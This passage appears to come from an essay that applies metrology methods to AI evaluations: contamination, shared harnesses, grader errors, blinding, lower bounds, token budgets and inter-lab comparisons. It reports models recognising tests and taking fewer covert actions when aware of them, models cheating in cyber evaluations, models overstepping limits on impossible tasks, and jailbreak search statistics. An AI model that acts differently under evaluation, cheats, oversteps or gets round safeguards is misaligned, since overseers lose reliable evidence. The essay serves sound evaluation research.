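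Changing part of a method can reveal an error that repetition would miss. Kumar compared the two ways of measuring the attraction and found that the twisting method always gave a slightly larger torque. The difference was about 1.9 piconewton metres for both copper and sapphire. Because sapphire is less dense and pulls more weakly, this was 137 parts per million of its torque, compared with 61 for copper. A calibration error would have been the same percentage for both materials. With only copper masses, the team could not have distinguished a calibration error from a fixed excess torque. The evidence is limited to four comparisons on one instrument, and it doesn't show which way of measuring is wrong or why.

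Kumar considers a measurement with an unrelated technique the decisive test. The new value is only about one standard uncertainty below the average of the 16 earlier measurements, so the French value now looks high. But leaving the French value out of the 16 lowers their Birge ratio only from 3.6 to 3.1. The other methods still disagree with one another, and repeating the French experiment couldn't resolve that.

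Repeating an AI evaluation with the same tasks and software shows whether the score depends on who ran the test, but not whether faults in the tasks or software distort it.

### What AI evaluators have in common

AI evaluators share more of their equipment than most physicists do. The table lists the main things they share and a way to detect the error each can cause.

| Shared by evaluators | Likely effect on scores | How to expose the error |
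|---|---|---|
| Public tasks that may be in the training data | Capability looks too high | Write new tasks of the same difficulty |
| An open-source harness | Either direction | Run the same tasks with another harness |
| A grader model | Either direction, and different for each model tested | Have people grade a sample |
| Access arranged by the developer | Either direction | Repeat part of the test on the public product |
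| Models that recognise a test | Behaviour looks too good, or capability too low | Compare with behaviour in real use |

There is direct evidence of this problem for public tasks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the code. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for problems in SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time for repositories outside the benchmark. Some of this gap may come from general familiarity with famous repositories, which would also help in real work. But any advantage from having seen the problems before raises scores no matter who runs the test, so evaluators' scores can agree and still all be too high.

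The size of the advantage varies between models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a popular public problem set, with their scores on about 1,200 new problems written to match it. People solved both sets equally often, and the solutions needed similar numbers of steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. A correction measured on one model therefore can't be applied to another.

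Such comparisons also need many tasks. If a model scores about 70% on 500 public tasks and 500 new ones, the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, so an advantage smaller than about 6 points would be hard to detect.

Several evaluators use the same harness. CAISI and Epoch AI, for example, both use Inspect. They add some of their own code, so they needn't share every error. But if evaluators all used Inspect's version of TruthfulQA, their results could agree closely without revealing the 22-point gap that Li and colleagues found between Inspect and another package.

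Changing the grader model is of limited help because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A panel of the best available graders may therefore catch few errors that one of them would miss. To check this, an evaluator needs some grades from people.

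Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and discusses how to make the results useful. More access doesn't necessarily make results more independent, because if a developer gives every evaluator the same early version of a model through the same connection, a wrong setting affects all their results.

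### When models recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can mislead every evaluator at once. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better at this.

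Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether models take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They altered the models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware, and more when they were less aware. Several evaluators may therefore find low rates of bad behaviour partly because all of their scenarios looked like tests.

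The error will differ between evaluators because some scenarios are more realistic than others. If four evaluators use obvious tests and a fifth uses a scenario that the model mistakes for real work, the fifth may report much more misbehaviour. The four obvious tests would then form the largest consistent subset, even though the fifth evaluator's higher rate is probably closest to how the model behaves in use.

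### Whether evaluators can copy NIST's envelope

AI evaluators usually know what score to expect, because the developer has already published one. An evaluator who gets 68% when the developer reported 76% will probably search the logs for crashed tools and badly formatted prompts, but one who gets 75% may not. This is Birge's mechanism, and it would pull evaluators' scores towards the developer's. No one has measured well how often it happens. Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond scores were very close to the developers' own, but both used the same questions, which is enough to explain the agreement.

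NIST's method of hiding the result is easy to copy for a total score. Someone outside the team picks a secret number, such as +9 points, and the harness adds it to every total it displays, so 62% appears as 71%. Because the number stays the same, the team can still see whether a new prompt or a bug fix raises the score and by how much, but not whether the score is getting closer to the developer's. For scores near 0% or 100%, the harness can apply the shift in log-odds, which keeps the displayed score between 0% and 100%.

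Evaluators need to read transcripts, but anyone who reads enough of them can estimate the true score. Evaluators can split the work so that each person who checks transcripts for faults sees only an ungraded sample, and the people who adjust the harness see only the shifted totals. Hiding which model produced a transcript is less reliable, since models often have a recognisable style or name themselves.

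Blinding also conflicts with elicitation to some extent. An evaluator trying to find out what a model can do has good reason to distrust a low score and keep working on the set-up. A blinded evaluator can still do that work, but needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the developer's figure. For example, the team could agree to check every failed run for a fixed list of faults and to stop changing prompts after a set number of attempts bring no improvement.

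A secret number can only prevent errors that come from the evaluator's expectations. It can't prevent errors caused by tasks in the training data, a biased grader, or a model that recognises the test. To avoid the last problem, the model would have to be unaware that it is being tested, much as patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug. Evaluators can work towards this by building scenarios from real tasks and checking whether another model can distinguish them from ordinary use.

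Blinding also gives less protection once the result is known. NIST's team analysed its data for almost two more years after Schlamminger opened the envelope. Late changes can have good reasons, such as a newly discovered fault. An AI evaluator who changes the harness after seeing the true score should publish the scores from before and after the change and explain the reason for it.

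## Capability results as lower bounds

Crashed tools, badly formatted prompts and exhausted budgets all make a model look less capable than it is. If most errors in capability evaluations work in this direction, the average of several evaluators' scores will be too low. The highest score may then be the best evidence of what the model can do. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that completes a task is able to complete it.
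2. A model that fails a task might still complete it with a better prompt, a better scaffold or a larger budget.
3. Each valid result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.
4. If several lower bounds are all correct, the highest one implies the rest.

In the five-evaluator example, this means the model can solve at least about 71% of the tasks. The scores of 52% to 58% from evaluators A to D are not evidence against this, because a model can do worse with a smaller budget. The lower bound of 71% is above the 60% threshold, while the estimates from the random-effects model (58.2%) and the largest consistent subset (54.8%) are below it.

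The 71% describes the model together with E's scaffold and budget. Anyone with the same resources could copy E's set-up, whatever the other four evaluators found with theirs.

### Limits in particle physics

Similarly, when particle physicists look for a rare decay and see none, they report an upper limit on how often it happens. If the decay would produce s events in their data on average, and nothing else could produce such events, the probability of seeing none is e^(−s). This is 5% when s is 3.0, so at 95% confidence they can exclude any decay rate that would produce more than three events on average.

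The Particle Data Group normally quotes the strongest limit in its summary tables and doesn't average limits. One experiment might show that a decay happens fewer than five times in a billion, and another that it happens fewer than two times in a billion. Both can be right, and averaging the limits to 3.5 in a billion would discard part of what the second experiment established.

The group makes an exception for the very few limits it can rewrite as measured values with bell-curve errors. AI scores such as 71 ± 1 are already in that form, so the physicists' practice doesn't by itself justify taking the highest score. Doing so requires evidence that the errors missing from the stated uncertainties mainly lower scores.

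### Scores at larger token budgets

There is good evidence of this for compute budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, tested frontier models on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, and measured how performance changed as the token budget increased.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On two sets of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

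A cap on tokens affects long tasks most. For 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute and millions for tasks that take an hour. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

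AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that the most capable models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the smaller budget understated the length by a factor of seven. The 14-hour figure is probably partly extrapolated, because AISI has described the longest task in this set as taking 12 hours.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small token budget can also understate progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

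More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A small budget is therefore a less plausible explanation for a low score on a medical test than on a coding test.

### A test on a hardened network

In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened network in every completed run.

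The network, Zero Energy, simulates a company's systems. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the results, with times and costs from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

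| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore a lower bound on what the models can do under those conditions, but not on what they could do against a company whose security staff respond to an attack. AISI chose the first two conditions as part of what it set out to measure. The extra access was a mistake, and the only sure way to find out how much it helped is to fix it and rerun the test.

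Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both results can be right. But GPT-6 Astra could break into at least one hardened network, so it would have been wrong to conclude from Irregular's result that it couldn't break into any. Time limits can also make a model look less capable than it is. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have counted as failures.

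### Successes that aren't real

A model can pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to test. It may guess correctly, and random guessing scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. It may cheat, as all five models did in some of AISI's cyber evaluations. Or it may have seen the answer in training.

noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, but the model's training data may also have included write-ups of the older ones. The 39.0% score is the safer lower bound on its ability to exploit vulnerabilities that nobody has written about yet.

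False successes distort a maximum more than an average. Suppose a model cannot do a task, but each attempt has a 2% chance of passing because of a trick or a grading mistake. The average over 50 attempts will be only about 2 percentage points too high. But the probability that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so an evaluator who counts any success as proof of ability will probably reach the wrong conclusion. Taking the highest of several evaluators' scores has a similar effect, because it favours the evaluator with the most lenient grader.

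The remedy is to read the transcripts of the successful runs. E made about 2,060 attempts, of which about 1,460 succeeded. If reviewers read a random 100 of those successes and find them all genuine, they can conclude with 95% confidence, by the same calculation physicists use when they see no decays, that fewer than 3% of E's successes are false. That would lower the score by about 2 points at most. For the score to fall below the 60% threshold, more than 15% of the successes would have to be false.

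This check catches only faults that show in a transcript. A model may reproduce a solution memorized in training as if it had just worked it out, so reviewers also need results on new tasks.

### The bias of the maximum

Even if every success is genuine, the highest of several scores is likely to be too high, because a score is more likely to be the highest if it benefited from good luck. Suppose two evaluators measure the same true value, each with a standard uncertainty of u. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, but the gap has a mean size of 2u/√π, so the higher score is too high by u/√π, or 0.56u, on average. The bias grows with the number of results.

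| Equally good results | Average bias of the highest | Bias if u is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56u | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16u | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54u | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87u | 5.6 points |

Evaluators A to D show the effect. Their scores average 54.8%, and the highest of four equally good results with an uncertainty of 3 points should be about 3.1 points above the true value, or 57.9% here. C scored 58%, which is therefore no reason to think its set-up was better than the others, and "at least 58%" would overstate what the four evaluators found.

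E's score, by contrast, is 13 points above the next highest and has an uncertainty of only 1 point, so luck is very unlikely to have put E on top. To allow for having picked the highest result, one can set the five bounds so that there is a 95% chance that all of them are correct. If the bounds are independent, each must be correct with a probability of 0.95^(1/5), or 99.0%, which means subtracting 2.32 standard uncertainties from each score. The bound is then 68.7% for E, 51.0% for C and lower for the rest. The highest, 68.7%, is safe to use because there is a 95% chance that none of the five is too high. It allows only for sampling error, not for false successes.

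The same problem affects limits in physics. If five independent experiments each set a limit at 95% confidence, all five limits are correct only 77% of the time, and the strongest is the most likely to be wrong. The problem also affects Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which takes each model's highest score on a benchmark, so a model tested at ten settings has more chances of a lucky high score than a model tested at two.

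The evaluator can remove the bias by using the first round of results only to choose the best set-up, then running that set-up again and reporting only the second score. If C did this, its new score would probably be near 55%. The second round should use new tasks if the evaluator tuned the prompts or scaffold on the old ones.

### Reliability and METR's time horizons

A model that succeeds once may fail most of the time. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Both versions can complete it, but with 95% confidence, these counts show only that the success rate is above 9% for the early version and above 30% for the later one. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are consistent with a success rate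 as low as 78%.

How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times without being noticed has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the first failure alerts the defenders and prevents further attempts, the chance stays at 30%.

METR's time horizons make the required reliability explicit. METR (2026) assumes that a model's probability of completing a task that takes a person time t is

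p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β ),

where h is the length of task that the model completes half the time and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes with probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. If β were 1, a model with that horizon would complete 6.8-hour tasks (27/4) 80% of the time and 1.4-hour tasks (27/19) 95% of the time. The claim that the model can do 27-hour tasks is therefore true only if a 50% failure rate is acceptable.

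### Why capability is getting harder to measure

The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so tests soon run out of tasks that are hard enough. AISI had this problem with its cyber tasks. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models' success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. With the cap, it could calculate one, but the result understated what the models could do.

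METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also needs to know how long humans take to complete them, but no human attempt succeeded on some tasks, so METR had to estimate those times by other means.

Open-ended tasks are hard to grade as well. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A result sets a lower bound only if everyone agrees that the model succeeded. That agreement is much easier to get when the test is whether a program runs than when experts have to decide whether a research idea is good.

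Converting successes into hours adds another error, which can make a horizon too long or too short. For example, if METR overestimates how long people need for its tasks, the models' horizons will be too long. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be too long even if every success behind it is genuine.

METR's confidence intervals allow for chance in the choice of tasks and attempts. METR calculates them by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and repeating the fit each time. In March 2026, it corrected a software mistake that had added an extra penalty to the fit, so the earlier values of h and β weren't the best-fitting ones.

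These intervals treat the human times as exact. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested what happens without that assumption:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift human times by a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

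A factor of 2.3 would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as one would expect from an error that affects all tasks alike, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their rate of growth. An error that depends on the difficulty of the task could make the doubling time wrong too. For example, if METR's harder tasks attracted more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

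### Reporting the score at each budget

If evaluators use the lower-bound argument to blame every failure on poor elicitation, they can never conclude that a model lacks a capability. This is a problem because developers and governments sometimes need that conclusion to show that a model is below a capability threshold.

AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how the score changes with the compute budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more compute of the same kind probably won't help, and the failures become evidence of the model's limits. They are still weaker evidence than successes, since a better scaffold might raise the whole curve. The evidence of a limit would be stronger if the curve levelled off at the same score with several good scaffolds.

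Such curves don't always require many more runs. If E's logs record how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, E can calculate its score at any smaller budget by counting later successes as failures. If 55% of E's attempts had succeeded within the budget that A to D used, the five results would agree, and the budget would explain the conflict without anyone repeating a test. This works best if the scaffold doesn't show the model how many tokens remain, because seeing a low count may change how the model works on the task.

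Large budgets are expensive, so evaluators also need to know when to stop. AISI has looked at the cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, because few attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake. The model can still solve more tasks with a budget above the one where cost per success is lowest, so an evaluator who stops there will miss the hardest tasks, which may matter most for a capability threshold.

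### Propensities and safeguards

The argument for taking the highest score doesn't apply to a model's propensities. Someone who wants to use a capability can choose the set-up that works best and use it every time. But most of the situations in which a model misbehaves of its own accord come up in ordinary use without anyone choosing them, some often and others hardly ever.

For harms that add up, the useful figure is therefore an average over expected use:

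expected rate = Σ fₛrₛ,

where fₛ is the share of use that situation s accounts for and rₛ is how often the model misbehaves in it. Suppose that a model oversteps its limits in 40% of runs when a task is impossible and in 0.5% of other runs. If 2% of real tasks are impossible, the expected rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 1.3%. An evaluator who tested only impossible tasks would report 40%, and taking the highest result would exaggerate the rate in ordinary use about thirtyfold.

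The 40% still matters if a single incident could do irreparable harm, or if somebody could deliberately give the model impossible tasks. In those situations, the relevant figure is the worst-case rate, and the highest rate any evaluator has found is a lower bound on it. The average is hard to calculate because the shares fₛ are often unknown, particularly before a model's release.

For safeguards, the highest score can be the wrong one to choose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That average over a set of attacks suggests how the model would fare against people who try similar prompts, but not against someone who keeps looking for a prompt that works. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about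 59% of the time.

OpenAI also uses automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. If four evaluators fail to find one and a fifth succeeds, the fifth result shows that a determined attacker can get past the safeguards, and averaging the five results would hide this. These results put a lower bound on the attacker's ability, just as capability results do for the model's, because an attacker who fails may only have given up too soon. Safeguard results therefore need to be reported with the attackers' budget too, since "no universal jailbreak found" is much weaker evidence after ten hours of searching than after a thousand.

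## Comparisons arranged in advance

The methods described so far start with results that already disagree. Physical laboratories also look for disagreement by measuring the same thing under agreed conditions before any decision depends on the answer. When two laboratories later report different values for something new, they know how far apart their results usually are.

### How laboratories compare themselves

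In the comparisons between national institutes, known as key comparisons, each institute sends its result to the organiser before seeing anyone else's. The organiser then publishes each institute's degree of equivalence, which is its distance from the reference value x_ref together with an uncertainty:

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref, with U(dᵢ) = 2u(dᵢ).

The factor of 2 makes this roughly a 95% interval. If x_ref is a weighted average that includes institute i, the institute's own result has pulled the average towards itself. The covariance of xᵢ and x_ref is then u(x_ref)², which gives

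u(dᵢ)² = uᵢ² − u(x_ref)².

If the average leaves institute i out, the minus becomes a plus.

In the five-evaluator example, suppose the reference value is the average of evaluators A to D, 54.8 ± 1.5. A's degree of equivalence is then −2.8 points with a U of 5.2, so A agrees with the reference value. E's is +16.3 points with a U of 3.6, so E does not. If the reference value were the average of all five, A's degree of equivalence would be −14.0 points and E's +5.0. The gap between A and E is 19 points either way, so a direct comparison is better for anyone interested in two particular evaluators.

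Proficiency tests do a similar job for ordinary laboratories, such as those that check drinking water. A provider sends them all samples of the same material, and they treat these like any other sample. The provider scores each result as

z = (x − x_a)/σ,

where x_a is the assigned value and σ is the spread that the provider considers acceptable for the purpose. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory with a z beyond 3 in either direction has to find out what went wrong. If a test for AI evaluators fixed the compute budget, with an assigned value of 55% and a σ of 4 points, and E still reported 71%, its z would be 4.

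A reference material is a stable substance with a certified value and uncertainty, such as serum with a known concentration of cholesterol. A laboratory measures it alongside its unknown samples. If the result is wrong, the laboratory can tell that its method is at fault without waiting for anyone else's results.

### What could play these parts for AI

The table suggests a counterpart for each of these tools.

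| In metrology | For AI evaluations | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Object that institutes pass round | Frozen open-weight model that every evaluator runs | Differences in servers, scaffold and settings |
| Reference material | Finished transcripts whose grades experts have agreed | A lenient or strict grader |
| Reference material | Tasks that a stored solution should always pass | Broken environments |
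| Blank sample | Empty answers, which should always fail | Tests that pass anything |
| Written procedure | Common baseline, with one setting changed at a time | The setting that causes a gap |

The frozen model needs open weights because developers change and retire the models they serve. Evaluators can confirm that they have the same weights by using a published checksum, a short code computed from the file. If two evaluators attempt each task in the earlier 200-question example ten times, the difference between their scores has a standard uncertainty of about 1.2 points. They could therefore detect a gap of about 2.5 points, which would have to come from their set-ups. Repeating the comparison on several frozen models would also show how large the dark uncertainty between evaluators usually is.

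An evaluator that scores the frozen model 5 points too low can't correct its score for a newer model by adding 5 points, because a scaffold can help one model and hinder another. Frozen models also go out of date. For example, if a frozen model stops early on hard tasks, testing it can't show whether the budget is large enough for newer models.

Evaluators can use a common protocol to find which settings affect results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times, then systematically varying the wording of prompts, the format of the data and faults such as timeouts. Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs but misses interactions between settings. Several evaluators could instead split the combinations in a factorial experiment between them. If each also ran the same baseline, they could separate differences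 between evaluators from the effects of their assigned settings.

### The joint testing exercises

The international network of AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second examined safety in different languages and had nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. One aim was to compare AI graders with human ones, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The same nine took part in the third exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

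In one part of the third exercise, Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, and the other institutes translated tasks and graded the transcripts. The sites therefore differed mostly in language and graders, so the results can't show whether two institutes would get the same score if each ran the test.

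One AI grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. When an agent began a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, human graders marked it as a failure, but some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The human graders also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Certified transcripts would need their own stated uncertainty for cases like this.

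Even the larger model's baseline pass rate in English differs, at 57.1% in the Canadian appendix and 60% in the French one. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, so the difference must come from the labels or the arithmetic. The two teams may have handled ungradable tasks differently.

The UK led the other part, on cybersecurity, which came closer to using a common protocol. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. All three used the same baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then changed one setting at a time.

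Most of the changes had little effect, and neither rewording the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the stronger model's average score on Intercode by about 39% but barely affected the weaker model. The likely reason is that the weaker model also had settings that stopped it from choosing improbable words, so the two models' sampling settings differed even when their temperatures matched. The report's closing summary attributes the drop to the weaker model, but the detailed results consistently show it for the stronger one.

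In the 2025 exercise, doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI later found that newer models solved some of its cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, so a limit based on that exercise would have been too low for those tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend checking the limit on a comparable model before each evaluation.

The shared protocol also gave every site the same faults. One Intercode task named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, and the transcript the team examined showed that the test environment couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. A stored solution that downloaded this file would have exposed the second fault, but a stored solution to the first task would have missed the wrong file name because it would have opened the right file.

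Three institutes ran the baseline, but the main results break the scores down by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. Publishing each institute's baseline score would have made the exercise a small key comparison with almost no extra work. Seah and colleagues also don't name the models, so nobody outside the network can add a result.

In a real key comparison, each institute uses its own equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented roles of all ten members in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya built new fraud tasks and tools for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator isn't independent unless it can run and repeat tests itself. An institute that only grades transcripts also can't discover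 an error in how another institute produced them.

The Singaporean and Korean institutes both had a larger role in a smaller follow-up, which tested how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) combines the scenarios, scaffolds, tools and scoring criteria that each institute developed.

### The network's advice

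In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document for automated evaluations. It advises evaluators always to use the same grading criteria and graders when comparing models. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance. The document does not cover propensities or safeguards, and it refers readers to other sources for problems specific to testing agents.

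One of its recommendations makes evaluators' results harder to compare. It suggests tuning the set-up on 70–80% of a benchmark's tasks and calculating the final score from only the remaining 20–30%. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks, and the standard error of a 70% score rises from 2.0 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.6. If two evaluators divide the tasks differently, their final scores also come from different tasks. A published split that everyone uses would solve that problem but would not reduce the standard error.

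The document also recommends checking early results against the developer's scores to catch faults such as a badly configured server. The check uses an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks. With five tasks and a true score of 70%, the standard uncertainty is 20 points, so the check can catch only large faults. A larger check would be more sensitive but would bring back Birge's problem, that people stop looking for errors once they reach the expected answer. Evaluators could avoid this by checking their set-up on a frozen model and keeping the new model's score hidden.

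### Two developers test each other's models

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its test for invented facts. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests.

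An outside developer can notice problems that a model's own developer has missed. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise didn't measure the same quantity twice. If both companies had run both sets of tests on one model from each, the eight results would have separated the effect of the test from the effect of who ran it, and shown whether either company's set-up favoured its own model.

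### What published results leave out

Readers can also compare results after publication if evaluators report enough about what they did. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 102,000 published results for missing information. They found 5,079 results for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, covering 401 models from eight organisations. Of these, 4,975 (98%) were missing the temperature or the maximum output length.

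At least two organisations had tested 166 of the models, and their scores for six model entries differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. For example, one organisation scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and another at 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models under one name.

Across the whole collection, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold ignores sampling error, so a difference above it isn't necessarily a conflict. On LiveMCPBench, scores from one set-up had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so two runs of it would differ by more than 5 points about half the time.

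Developers recorded less than outside evaluators did. In 180 cases where both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 17% for outside evaluators. For agent benchmarks, no entry gave the run's limits, such as a token budget. Some evaluators, such as CAISI, publish these details, so part of the gap may arise when people copy results into databases. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field may be empty because nobody captured the information.

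Even fully reported settings wouldn't explain every mismatch. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a shared format for results that can include the answer and score for each question. To test it, they reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores with official ones question by question. Total scores alone would not have revealed the causes of two mismatches they found. On one benchmark, the rerun and the official run used the same recipe but had no questions in common, because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low but non-zero scores.

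Sometimes one extra number is enough to reconcile two results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 with one script and 8.79 with another, from the same total prediction error. The first script divides that error by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words, so

word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(tokens per word).

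The two figures imply a ratio of about 1.28 tokens per word, which readers can use to convert one result into the other.

Tests for dangerous capabilities need more context than a score and its settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They should also state which results would indicate a dangerous capability or rule one out, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. The standard covers only the reporting, so a poor test can meet it.

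*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard's criteria to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Seven criteria were entirely unmet in all three reports, including those for an example question and a full account of elicitation.

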